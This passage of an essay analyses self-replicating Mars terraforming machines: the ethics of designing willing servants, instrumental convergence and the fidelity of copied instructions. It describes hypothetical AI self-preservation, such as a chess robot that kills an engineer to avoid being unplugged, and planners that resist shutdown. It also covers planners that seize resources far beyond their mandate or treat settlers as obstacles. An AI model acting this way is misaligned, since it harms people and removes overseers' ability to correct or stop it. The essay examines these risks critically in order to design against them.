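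It may also be unclear whether a planner's goal concerns Mars or whatever planet it is on. Dennett imagines a tribe with one word for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. The tribe then comes across acetylene and uses the same word for it. He thinks there may be no fact about whether this is a mistake, while his opponents think there is one even if nobody can discover it. The Mars designers could avoid most of this problem by having the seed check the planet's mass and orbit before it unpacks.

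On Millikan's account, the machines keep their purpose if the designers die out, because the deaths do not alter the machines' history. Dennett gives makers less authority over purpose. He compares relying on their intentions to asking an author to settle what a text means, and he thinks that what a thing does well is usually a better guide. A visitor to Mars in the production phase would find billions of machines releasing oxygen and stopping at 150 millibars. The visitor could reasonably conclude that the machines were for making air, even without knowing who the air was for.

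A visitor who came before the production phase might conclude that the machines were only for making more machines, since even a healthy line can copy itself for thirty generations before it releases any oxygen. On Millikan's theory, the units are for terraforming at every stage, and one that has lost the terraforming instructions is defective even before anyone has noticed. The theory works less well if a defective line ignores the switch to production and keeps copying for centuries. Its later members exist because their ancestors failed to stop, so although they are faulty by the designers' standard, their recent history implies that copying is what their parts are for.

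### May designers create machines that want to serve?

A function does not by itself give a thinking machine a reason to perform it. If Dennett is right, the function of human beings is to preserve genes, but someone who decides not to have children hasn't made a mistake. A Mars unit could likewise decide not to make oxygen without being mistaken. It might still continue for other reasons, such as wanting a habitable Mars or thinking one would be good. Gratitude to its makers is a weaker reason. In fact, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that people would owe more to thinking machines they had created than to human strangers, much as parents have special duties to their children.

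The NASA team had raised the issue briefly in 1980. It imagined machines sophisticated enough to recognise their relatives, deceive one another and return favours. People might then have "no further right to command them for our own purposes", and perhaps should quietly emancipate them. The team also noted that modern law, unlike Roman law, does not let parents enslave their children. But emancipation might change very little on Mars, because machines that wanted to terraform the planet would carry on.

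In *The ethics of robot servitude*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2007) defends creating non-human persons who want, by design, to do work that people find unpleasant. He argues that this would not be slavery, because slavery requires forcing someone to work against their will, and these robots would be willing. He compares them to retrievers, which breeders have given a love of fetching. Letting a retriever fetch does not wrong it, and Petersen does not think greater intelligence would obviously change that.

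In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine that makes people with any inborn desires its user selects. Humans did not choose their own hunger, he argues, and it is hard to see why a desire from evolution should belong to a person when one from an engineer does not. One objection is that a robot whose main desire is to do laundry has a poor life. Petersen questions whether anyone is harmed. If the user had pressed a different button, a different person would have existed, so the laundry robot has not lost a better life. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. Petersen admits that these questions have no settled answers and that he sometimes feels there is something "ethically fishy" about his conclusion.

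Petersen's defence has conditions that would restrict what the Mars designers could do with a fleet of thinking machines. He considers it wrong to give an existing person new desires that they would have rejected. A new owner could therefore write a different goal into the descriptions of future units but could not reprogram existing units against their will. Any unit that lost its desire to terraform through its own reasoning would have to be free to stop.

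The makers would also have duties when the work ran out. Petersen says that if people no longer needed clean clothes, they should give the laundry robot some unnecessarily dirty ones. On Mars, the work is scheduled to end after about 350 years, leaving 18 billion units that still want to make oxygen. Continuing would spoil the atmosphere, and Petersen compares the question of switching off such a robot to euthanasia. The designers would do better to give the units a desire they could still satisfy once Mars was finished, such as looking after the planet.

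In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) reject Petersen's conclusion. One of their examples is a talking cow in a Douglas Adams novel that is eager for restaurant guests to eat it. They think its creators wronged it by making it unable to see that its life matters more than somebody's dinner. They object for similar reasons to a robot butler that would burn off its own legs to make its owner smile.

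A Mars unit is more like Schwitzgebel and Garza's Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to set off on a three-day dive into the Sun to collect scientific data. The probe knows why its makers built it and is delighted with its mission. Schwitzgebel and Garza find this case the hardest to judge. The mission has real value, and they feel there is something fitting about a being doing what every part of its body is suited to do. This is about as close as a function comes to providing a reason, though they refuse to say the same of the butler.

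Schwitzgebel and Garza object that the probe never had a chance to want anything else. They contrast it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, learns about other ways of life and eventually chooses the same mission. The two might differ only in their memories, but Second Probe has made the choice more freely. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore propose that any AI able to reflect on its values as people do should have the time and experience to explore and perhaps change them.

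Petersen thinks freedom cannot depend on how a person came to exist, so an engineered duplicate of a naturally evolved person would be exactly as free as the original. That is a good point about inborn desires, which nobody chooses, but it does not quite answer the objection, because Sun Probe lacks Second Probe's years of reflection and so is not its duplicate. On Mars, though, the designers could produce real duplicates. One unit might spend decades considering its values and then copy the state of its "brain" into its offspring, so that the whole fleet inherited its conclusions. Petersen's argument implies that every copy would be as free as the first unit, but only the first would clearly have had the opportunity that Schwitzgebel and Garza ask for.

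Schwitzgebel's later paper, *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), leaves history aside and considers only the result. He argues that a being with the moral standing of a human should see itself as an equal, and that one that always puts human interests first does not. Petersen had compared willing robots to human employees. Schwitzgebel replies that a human dishwasher normally takes the job because it serves his own interests, and he need not treat those interests as less important than his employer's. He concedes that classical utilitarians will probably disagree, since a world full of happy servants contains a great deal of pleasure.

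Other critics reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that the design violates the servants' autonomy. Chomanski (2019) argues in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* that the fault lies with the creators, who show the vice of manipulativeness.

None of these objections applies to a machine that only heats soil on a fixed program. Petersen thinks serious moral consideration can begin only with the ability to learn, and Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that human-like rights require at least the potential for consciousness. If the units did qualify, the freedom to reconsider their values would conflict with the designers' need for the same goals in every unit. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that free machines would be less useful and more dangerous, and they suggest it may be wise never to build them.

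They also advise against building anything whose moral status is unclear, because people would risk either sacrificing human interests for unconscious devices or treating persons as tools. Replication would magnify such an error, since one misjudgement about the seed would apply to all 18 billion units. This is a reason to make the units as simple as the work allows.

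## Replication as a means to an end

A simple unit copies itself because it is programmed to, but a planner might also do so because it had worked out that copies would help it reach its goal. The NASA team described self-replicating factories as "not ends in themselves", since people would build them for their products. The best number of factories would depend on how much product people needed and when, how fast a factory worked and how fast it copied itself. The team expected engineers to settle that number in advance. A planner on Mars could make the same calculation and choose a far larger fleet than its designers had in mind.

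### From a large task to more machines

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the general reasoning in *The basic AI drives* (2008) and illustrated it with a chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). For a Mars unit, it has five premises:

1. The unit is a planner, not a fixed program or a regulator.
2. The task is large, and more labour, material and energy would complete it sooner or more reliably.
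3. A copy with the same goal supplies labour. It is also insurance, because the work continues if a landslide buries the original.
4. A broken or disconnected unit does no work, so the planner has a reason to protect itself even if it places no value on its own survival.
5. Nothing else in the goal counts against any of this.

The planner will therefore try to copy itself, acquire materials and energy, and survive, whatever its task. By similar reasoning, it will try to keep its goal unchanged, which matters most once machines design their successors. The argument for survival is the simplest. Omohundro later summarized it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), which argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off.

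The fifth premise is easy to overlook. By "drives", Omohundro means tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". His chess robot's only goal is to win games. It would kill an engineer who kept trying to unplug it, because its goal gives no weight to murder. Omohundro proposes building machines with cooperative goals and constraining them with laws, much as societies constrain dangerous people.

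The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same means because those means help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes survival, better technology and more resources. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses factories as its example. A machine could use them to build computers that calculate digits of pi, to make diamonds or to build walls around its own reward button. A Mars unit is already a factory that can build factories, so it could start building more of them immediately.

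According to the same page, an instrumental goal lasts only as long as it is useful. A robot sent for coffee avoids trucks because it can't fetch coffee if it is crushed, but it would sacrifice itself if that were the best way to deliver the cup. Likewise, a planner on Mars might let the fleet dismantle it for parts if that best served its goal. Omohundro thinks copies would usually still try to preserve themselves, because each would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Units with identical descriptions would have less reason to doubt one another.

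### The fleet that finishes first

At the rate Freitas assumes, one unit working alone would need 6 × 10¹² years to make enough oxygen for Mars. If N units share the work, and the fleet grows by simple doubling, the whole project takes

T = 1 + log₂ N + 6 × 10¹²/N

years. Each extra doubling adds a year of growth and halves the time needed for production. It is worth doing whenever production would otherwise take more than two years. The total is shortest when N is 6 × 10¹² × ln 2, or about 4.2 trillion units.

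| Units | Growth (years) | Production (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 billion (all that fit on Mars) | 35 | 330 | 365 |
| 180 billion | 38 | 33 | 72 |
| 1.8 trillion | 42 | 3.3 | 45 |
| 4.2 trillion | 43 | 1.4 | 44 |
| 100 trillion | 48 | 0.06 | 48 |

A fleet told only to finish as soon as possible would therefore aim for about 230 times as many units as Mars can hold, which would cut the job from 365 years to about 44. At Freitas's faster growth rate, the fleet that finishes soonest has 6 trillion units and takes 31 years. Most of the time saved comes from the first tenfold increase in fleet size, so even a planner that cared only moderately about speed would have reason to seek more room.

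Mars has too little room and power for 4.2 trillion units. At a megawatt each, they would use about 200 times all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Enough rock is easier to find. The machinery would weigh about 4 × 10¹⁷ kilograms, less than the oxygen it is meant to make. At the NASA team's figure of 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, the fleet would have to process roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, the mass Freitas gives for the asteroid Hektor. Each square metre of solar panel in space near Mars would also receive four times as much light as the average square metre of the planet's surface. A planner trying to finish quickly therefore has a reason to move the fleet to the asteroids. Even if the move and shipping the oxygen back added a century, Mars would have its air more than 200 years sooner.

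Freitas's plan for Venus already uses an asteroid and the Moon in this way, though on human instructions. He also calculated that replicators could in theory turn the whole asteroid belt into machinery in 42 years and Jupiter in 52. He left crowding, transport and heat out of the calculation, and conceded that the work might take ten or a hundred times longer.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled this kind of expansion in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They divide the universe into regions and let an agent act and use resources in each. The agent's utility, a number measuring how well an outcome serves its goal, is the sum of its utilities across the regions. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns all the resources the agent puts into a region and sometimes more, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and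 resources from there would let it do better elsewhere, every best plan involves taking some. An agent that cares only about the air on Mars is indifferent to the asteroid belt, and sending a seed to multiply on an asteroid is a cheap lunch.

### Goals with limits

The designers could remove much of this incentive by setting a limit, most simply a cap of 18 billion units. Enforcing the cap is a separate problem, but even a planner that obeys it may defeat its purpose by making each unit ten times larger, or by building oxygen plants that cannot copy themselves and so do not count as units. A cap on total tons of machinery would prevent both, though the planner would still have reason to seek more energy and better sites. The designers would also have to say whether the cap covers the units working at one time, which would let the fleet replace its losses indefinitely, or all the units ever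 built, which would make the fleet shrink for three centuries.

With a deadline, by contrast, finishing early brings no benefit. Finishing within 400 years takes about 16 billion units, which fit on Mars. Finishing within 100 years would take 96 billion, five times as many as the planet can hold, so this method suits only patient designers. They must also avoid telling the planner to be as certain as possible of finishing on time. Spare units always help a little against dust storms and breakdowns, so that goal sets no limit on the fleet's size. Requiring only 99 per cent confidence would fix this, but a plan with four trillion units would also meet the deadline, and a planner that ranks it equally with a smaller plan might choose either. To make the planner prefer the smaller fleet, the designers would have to penalise extra machinery.

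The designers could also specify the result, 150 millibars of oxygen. They would then have to choose whether the planner's goal is to reach that pressure or to maintain it. The target is modest, but a planner whose goal is to maintain it for as long as possible would never finish. Rocks may go on absorbing oxygen, asteroids may strike, and settlers may light fires or turn machines off. The planner would therefore have reasons to keep the whole fleet running, stockpile parts and watch for asteroids, and it might treat people as another disturbance.

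If the goal is to reach the target once and then stop, the planner has no reason to do anything afterwards, including survive. This is safer, but the planner could still do a lot of damage on the way to the target. It could also have trouble establishing that it had finished. Its sensors might be wrong, so it could build more sensors, and then others to check those. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but a planner with nothing else to do might keep going for even a tiny gain. A fixed standard of proof, such as a year of matching readings, would end the checking. The air would still need to be maintained after that, which a regulator could do without the risks of a planner.

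### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Replication becomes a means to an end only if a machine can plan. A fixed program for making 18 billion copies would make that many even if four trillion would finish the job sooner. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks why an intelligent machine must have desires, when so much technology works without them. The NASA team argued that a remote factory would need goals to cope with surprises. But designers could let a planner run each unit's furnace and leave the copying to a fixed program, so that no unit plans the size of the fleet.

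Gallow's main objection applies to planners too. He argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates what would be useful to have with what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to make a billion dollars because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. He also imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to gather resources or improve itself, the milk would arrive later.

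On Mars, the same instruction has the opposite effect because the job is much bigger. If one machine would need W times its own replication time to do a job that copies can share, making even one copy saves time only when W is more than 2. For large jobs, the fastest fleet has about W × ln 2 machines. W is far below 1 for the milk and 6 trillion for the Martian atmosphere. The argument for copying therefore holds for very large tasks that many machines can share, which is a narrower claim than Bostrom's.

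Gallow's point about drawbacks also weakens the case for leaving Mars, because improving the furnaces may be an easier way to save time. Each unit's megawatt could in theory make about 3,200 tons of oxygen a year instead of 100. With perfect furnaces, the 18 billion units on Mars could finish the project in about 46 years. Extra units would then save at most six years, and travelling to the asteroids could easily take longer than that. Real furnaces would be less efficient. At a quarter of the perfect efficiency, the project would take 77 years, and a larger fleet could save up to 36. Whether the planner leaves therefore depends on engineering details that nobody yet knows.

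Other agents can also make resources harder to acquire, since they may defend what they own. Trading with them often takes fewer resources than fighting. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, an agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from taking the resources by force. This incentive to trade offers little protection on an empty planet, because the fleet would meet no rivals as it grew, and billions of machines would already be there when the first settlers arrived.

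Gallow also tested the claim that convergence holds for almost any goal. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown, and gives every way the world could turn out, W, a number D(W) for how well it would satisfy her. Her expected utility for an act A is

Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if she does A. Gallow draws the numbers at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. In a single decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. If the choice is between making a copy and dancing the Macarena, the odds are even.

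When Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases. She tends to choose acts with predictable results, because the value of an uncertain act is an average over many good and bad outcomes and so is seldom the highest. In many situations she also tends to keep her desires. And she tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for any one of a hundred others, she will probably wait, since today's is unlikely to be her favourite.

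Gallow shows that the last bias need not favour survival and copying. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. The bias makes her more likely to play roulette. He adds that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be improbable.

One could object that random desires and abstract prizes ignore how resources help with many later plans. This objection is fair for Gallow's single decisions but less so for his sequences. A better reply for Mars is that designers choose the fleet's goal rather than pick it at random, and its consequences can be calculated. Gallow's results limit what anyone can predict about an unknown machine, but they do not change the calculation for a fleet whose goal is to finish quickly.

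### How far a planner would go

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, separates three claims: that certain means would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue those means, and that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments that AI threatens human survival depend on the third claim, and Thorstad thinks the leading ones do not establish it. Money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

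The Mars calculation supports the first two claims for a planner that prioritizes speed. It does not by itself support the third, because a fleet can mine a lifeless asteroid without harming anyone. A planner that gives too little weight to people's interests becomes dangerous if it needs something they also need, or if they try to stop it.

*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* also expects a realistic AI to have many goals, but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that at least one of those goals would probably benefit from large-scale infrastructure. Whether extra goals restrain a planner or give it more to build depends on how the goals combine. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent whose concern for a region has an upper limit will still take resources from that region when the gain elsewhere exceeds the limit. An unlimited wish to save time could therefore outweigh a limited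 concern for the settlers.

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad answered that designers set these weights and could make the region where people live count for a great deal. They could also cap the agent's utility, so that no gain elsewhere would be large enough to justify a catastrophe. This is a good answer if someone can write the weights into the seed as numbers, but it is less reassuring if the planner has to learn what people value.

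Thorstad is more persuasive about a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It shows that, for any set of rewards, most ways of reassigning them among an agent's possible states favour acts that keep more states within reach. Shutdown leaves the agent in one state for ever, so most reassignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. By the same count, most agents would choose to go there. If a sensible agent would see Dreamland as just another way of being switched off, the number of states does not determine its choice.

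He also doubts that reassigning rewards shows much about real agents. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would make them rob old ladies, but that does not mean decent people are decent by luck. The Mars seed would similarly get its values from design, training and testing rather than by chance, so the theorem alone gives little reason to expect a fleet to resist shutdown.

Thorstad's evidence that machines will understand human values is weaker. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. So a model can identify an unacceptable method even when its instructions mention only speed. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a planner would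 do over several centuries. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, though he insists that anyone who expects machines to lack the motivation must argue for it.

Good moral judgement might not be enough for the Mars fleet anyway. Dismantling an asteroid to give Mars air two centuries sooner is not obviously wrong in the way that giving everyone cancer is. Some designers would be delighted, and others would want the asteroid left alone. A planner with excellent values could still choose wrongly if nobody had told it what its designers preferred.

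## Whether instructions survive billions of copyings

Even if the designers tell the first machine exactly what they want, the fleet has to copy those instructions 18 billion times. A single copying error could change the oxygen target or delete the order to stop. Scientists have argued about such errors since the 1970s, mostly about those in probes that would copy themselves from star to star. Mars is an easier case because its fleet needs fewer copies and finishes making them within decades.

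### The quarrel over interstellar probes

Freitas and Merkle report that when Michael Arbib suggested self-replicating probes in 1974, he immediately asked, "What if they start to mutate?" The question became important in 1980, when the physicist Frank Tipler used such probes to argue that humans are alone in the galaxy. He reasoned that any advanced civilisation would send them out and that they would have reached every star by now, yet nobody has found one here.

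Several readers objected to a short version of his argument in letters that Physics Today printed in March 1982 under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. Gregory Benford of the University of California, Irvine, wrote that the machines would mutate as living things do, "because no template can assure certain fidelity in reproduction". He said cosmic rays would keep altering the machines, and their motivations might change. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj thought the machines would start eating one another once the coded message that let them recognise their own kind broke down. They added that a system with no defects would use infinite energy.

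Carl Sagan and William Newman published the best-known objection in 1983. They held that no prudent civilisation would build such probes, because a mutation might make some of them destroy their makers' world or reproduce without limit, which could turn the whole galaxy into probes. The spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams points out that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster replication than Tipler did.

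Tipler had already acknowledged the danger in his 1980 paper and offered an answer that Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, considers one of the best available. Unlike evolution, engineers can plan ahead, so they can design a machine so that any altered copy fails to work. This requires much less than the perfect copying that the Nadjs considered impossible, because errors can occur as long as the machines that inherit them do not work.

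### How large a number 18 billion is

Wiley also argued that exploring the galaxy would take relatively few copyings, about 10¹¹, or one for each star. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never have cancer. Wiley concluded that a galaxy of probes no better protected than human cells would run about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk. For the Mars fleet, the same calculation gives less than a five-hundred-thousandth.

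The comparison is weaker than it looks, because human cells constantly pick up new mutations as they copy their DNA. People survive because most mutations are harmless, a cancer usually needs several in the same cell, and the body destroys many damaged cells. Wiley's figure is therefore some evidence that runaway copying can be rare, but hardly any that a fleet would keep its oxygen target, since a body tolerates countless small changes that the Mars designers would want to prevent.

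Wiley's other comparison, with computer memory, is better. Each bit in a computer's working memory is a tiny electrical charge that leaks away, so the machine has to keep renewing it. Wiley says it does so thousands of times a second. Ordinary chips need only about 16 renewals a second, but at that rate a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory still renews its bits some 6 × 10¹⁹ times a year. If a Mars unit's description is 10¹² bits long, the whole fleet copies 1.8 × 10²² bits, about as many as 300 laptops renew in a year. Engineers already handle this amount of copying, although errors occasionally change a bit in a laptop's memory.

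### Correcting errors and catching them

An *error-correcting code* adds extra bits to a text so that a machine can repair damage. The simplest code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote, which fails only when at least two of the three copies are wrong. If each copy has a probability p of being wrong, the vote fails with a probability of about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ when p is one in a billion.

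*Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes a more compact code, the Golay code, which stores 12 bits of data in a block of 23, less than twice the original space. Any two valid blocks differ in at least seven places, so a block with up to three errors is still closer to the right version than to any other, and a machine can restore it.

The table shows how many of the fleet's 18 billion copyings would alter the description if it is 10¹² bits long and p is one in a billion.

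| Method | Stored bits per bit of text | Copyings that alter the text |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 1 | all 18 billion |
| Three copies and a vote | 3 | about 54,000 |
| Five copies and a vote | 5 | about 0.0002 |
| Golay code | 1.9 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

Storing two more copies of each bit cuts the number of errors by a factor of 300 million, which is the practical reply to the Nadjs even if perfect copying is out of reach. That figure assumes that bits fail independently. A burst of radiation or a faulty chip can ruin many neighbouring bits together, so designers would keep the copies well apart. Freitas's 1980 design for an interstellar probe stored its self-description in six separate places.

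Correction will sometimes fail, and a *checksum* can catch the errors it misses. A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole text so that almost any change to the text changes the number. After copying a description, a unit recalculates the checksum from the copy and discards the copy if the result differs from the original number. With a good 256-bit checksum, a randomly altered text has a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, of producing the right number.

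### A calculation for Mars

The two methods together should make accidental changes very rare. Take the following assumptions:

- The description is 10¹² bits long. The NASA team put its seed's memory at 272 billion bits, so this is generous.
- After correction, each bit still has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of being wrong in any one copying, slightly better than three copies and a vote would achieve.
- The fleet makes 1.8 × 10¹⁰ copies.
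- Every unit checks every copy with a 256-bit checksum.

The expected number of altered copies is

10¹² × 10⁻¹⁸ × 1.8 × 10¹⁰ = 18,000

or about 4,900 with NASA's figure. Multiplying 18,000 by 2⁻²⁵⁶ gives the expected number that slip past the checksum, roughly 10⁻⁷³. The fleet could cover a planet around every star in the galaxy without the checksum ever missing an error.

Without a checksum, more than 18,000 units would end up with faulty instructions, because units inherit their parents' errors. The total depends on how many copyings separate each unit from the seed. With simple doubling, that number is at most 34, and it averages 17 because older units keep making copies alongside newer ones. Each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of an error, so the average unit has a 17-in-a-million chance of carrying one, or about 300,000 faulty units among 18 billion.

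Most fleets would have about half that number, but a few very unlucky ones raise the average. In one fleet in a million, the seed's first copy would be faulty, and half the planet's machines would inherit the error. In a typical fleet, the first error would occur after about 20 years, when the fleet passed a million units. The early copies are therefore worth checking with extra care, and they are also the easiest to check because there are so few of them.

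### Scrambling the whole description

A checksum works only if the unit runs it and acts on the result, and a fault could disable the check without stopping production. The nanotechnology guidelines that the Foresight Institute drafted in 1999 and 2000 include a way to avoid this problem. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, reprint the rule that a replicator should encrypt its instructions so "that any replication error will randomize its blueprint".

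With a suitable cipher, changing one bit of the encrypted text turns the whole decrypted text into gibberish. The designers would have to choose carefully, because some common ciphers garble only a short block and others only a single bit. The copier would duplicate the encrypted text without reading it, and the constructor would decrypt it before building anything. Ordinary error correction would repair most of the damage before decryption, and any remaining error would make the decrypted text unusable.

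For the Mars fleet, this would largely remove the weakness in von Neumann's scheme, in which a fault in the task part's instructions does not interfere with copying. One wrong digit in the oxygen target would also scramble the instructions for the furnace and the constructor, so the line would end there. A unit could not skip the test, because it cannot build anything without decrypting the text. The protection stops once the text is decrypted. An error in the constructor's working copy can still produce one badly built unit, but that unit would carry a correct encrypted description for its own offspring.

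Dyson, whose lecture had helped start the subject, found encryption the most interesting idea in the guidelines, but for a different reason. Encryption would stop outsiders from hijacking the machines. He wondered whether living cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses.

### What can go wrong despite the checks

The figure of 10⁻⁷³ holds only if every checker works. If one checker in a million is stuck and passes everything, the expected number of altered copies that get through, out of 18,000, is about 0.02. If one in a thousand is stuck, the number is 18. A longer checksum would not lower these numbers, but a second check would. If the new unit also tested its own description before starting, an altered copy would get through only if both checkers failed.

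Two checkers of the same design can share a design mistake, though. A programming error in the seed's checking routine would be copied into every unit, and the error-correcting code would preserve it, along with any mistake the designers made about Mars.

A mutation can also damage the safeguard itself. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider probes with a "kill code" that shuts them down if they have changed. They note that a mutation might weaken the code, so that an altered probe is more likely to die but does not stop at once. Von Neumann proved in the 1950s that a machine made of unreliable parts can be about as reliable as its designers like, if each part's failure rate is below a certain threshold and there are enough spare parts. The same method can make checkers more reliable, but every unit then needs more hardware.

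Wiley would rely on the machines' own judgement. He expects advanced probes to be at least as intelligent as people, so they could notice when one of their offspring is "severely and harmfully abnormal". As a test for prejudice against computers, he suggests that anyone who cannot imagine a group of brilliant, wise humans turning into a cancer on the galaxy should not expect it of probes. But this assumes that the probes stay wise, which is part of what Sagan and Newman doubted. An intelligent parent might also fail to notice that its offspring's oxygen target was 160 millibars instead of 150, and a parent that already had the wrong target would see nothing abnormal in offspring that shared it.

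Storage could cause more errors than copying does. During the production phase, the units have to keep their instructions intact for 330 years. If each unit reads, corrects and rewrites its description once a day, that makes about 120,000 rewrites. At the error rate assumed above, about 11 per cent of the fleet would have an altered description by the end. Daily checksums would find these errors, and a unit could replace its description with a neighbour's. Even if errors remained, the units would not pass them on, because they make no copies of themselves during this phase.

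Some changes to the instructions are deliberate. Ellery says self-replicating machines can never become obsolete, because their makers can broadcast new designs to them. But a unit that compares its instructions with the seed's original checksum will reject every improvement as an error. The usual solution is a *digital signature*. The designers sign each new version with a secret number kept on Earth. The units carry a public number that can confirm a signature but not create one. A random error has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, but a foolish update signed with the secret number would pass every check. If the designers lost that number, nobody could correct the instructions again.

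Learning is harder to accommodate. Ellery would prevent it by storing the control system in read-only form, so that a probe could never depart from its program. Yet he also says in the same paper that a probe needs to learn or evolve to cope with different star systems. If the Mars units are to adjust their furnaces to local soil, some of their memory has to change, and no checksum computed in advance can cover that part. Error correction will then preserve what a unit has learned as faithfully as the designers' original instructions.

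### Worn copies of perfect instructions

The machines themselves may get worse "without a single bit being changed" in their computers. Kowald (2015), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, offers this as the reason nobody has found alien probes in the solar system. Tools cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy, so a slightly inaccurate machine builds a less accurate copy, which builds a worse one.

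Kowald, who works on ageing at Newcastle University, took the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists worried that ribosomes' mistakes would multiply until the cell could make no working proteins, which they called an *error catastrophe*. Mathematical models showed that this happens only if accuracy is below a threshold. Living cells normally stay above that threshold, where the error rate settles at a steady level.

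A simple formula shows why there is a threshold. Let each generation inherit a fraction a of its parent's inaccuracy, e, and add a fixed amount b of its own:

eₙ₊₁ = a eₙ + b

If a is less than 1, the inaccuracy levels off at b/(1 − a), but if a is 1 or more, it grows without limit. The outcome depends on whether a machine can make parts more accurate than its own.

Kowald's model covers only the bad case. A probe's quality after n generations is S(n) = qⁿ, where q is the share that survives each copying, and the time needed to make the next copy is

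T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall speed and S_d is the quality below which copying stops altogether. He chose a loss of 5 per cent per generation, a limit of 10 per cent and a starting time of 500 years. The probes slow down from the beginning and fail after 45 generations. With stars five light years apart, they take 29,000 years to explore the first 100 light years and another 114,000 for the next 100, and they never get past 225.

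On Mars, the same losses would slow the fleet but not stop it. If the seed starts with a replication time of one year, a unit in the 34th generation would work at 17 per cent of the seed's quality and need more than eleven years to make a copy. Few units would belong to such late generations, because the seed and its early copies would keep building good machines, provided they did not wear out. With simple doubling, the fleet would reach 18 billion units in roughly 55 years instead of 35. The losses would do more serious damage in the production phase, because the average unit would be only about half as good as the seed. If oxygen output fell in proportion, that phase would last about 660 years.

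Manufacturing errors can even change the goal of a regulator, because its target depends on a sensor as well as a stored number. Suppose each unit calibrates its offspring's pressure sensor against its own, and the new sensor always reads 1 per cent lower. After 34 generations, a unit would keep making oxygen until the real pressure was 211 millibars, even though its stored target was still 150 and a checksum would detect no error.

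Kowald agrees that designers could avoid the catastrophe with better tools and more inspections, but he doubts that they would. High accuracy means rejecting more parts and building more inspection equipment, which slows replication. Designers who live for a few centuries, or even a few thousand years, would rather have quick results from nearby stars than a probe that can copy itself for ever. So he expects them to settle for machines that eventually fail.

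For Mars, this reasoning instead favours better copies over faster ones, because copying takes only about a tenth of the project. If better workmanship doubled the replication time, the growth phase would last about 34 years longer, whereas machines of half the quality would add 330 years to the production phase. The designers also know how many generations they need, so they can work out how much quality each generation can lose. To keep even the last units at 90 per cent of the seed's quality, they would have to limit the loss to 0.3 per cent per generation.

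Ellery (2022) misses the point of Kowald's argument. He describes the problem as a build-up of mutations and recommends error-correcting codes, which cannot fix physical defects such as a bent axle. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) corrects this by recommending codes for the instructions and "precision measurement and calibration" for the hardware. He covers the hardware in a single sentence, citing a history of precision engineering but giving no model.

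He is probably still right, because engineers have long made accurate things with less accurate ones. For example, they can produce three flat metal plates from three uneven ones by repeatedly comparing them in pairs and scraping down the high spots. Designers can also stop errors from accumulating by having each machine measure against a standard it does not inherit from its parent. Every Mars unit could check its thermometers against the melting point of a pure metal and its pressure sensors against the weight of a column of liquid. A sensor might still be 1 per cent out, but its offspring would not inherit that error. No one has shown that a whole factory can do this for all its parts without outside help.

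### Keeping a goal for millions of years

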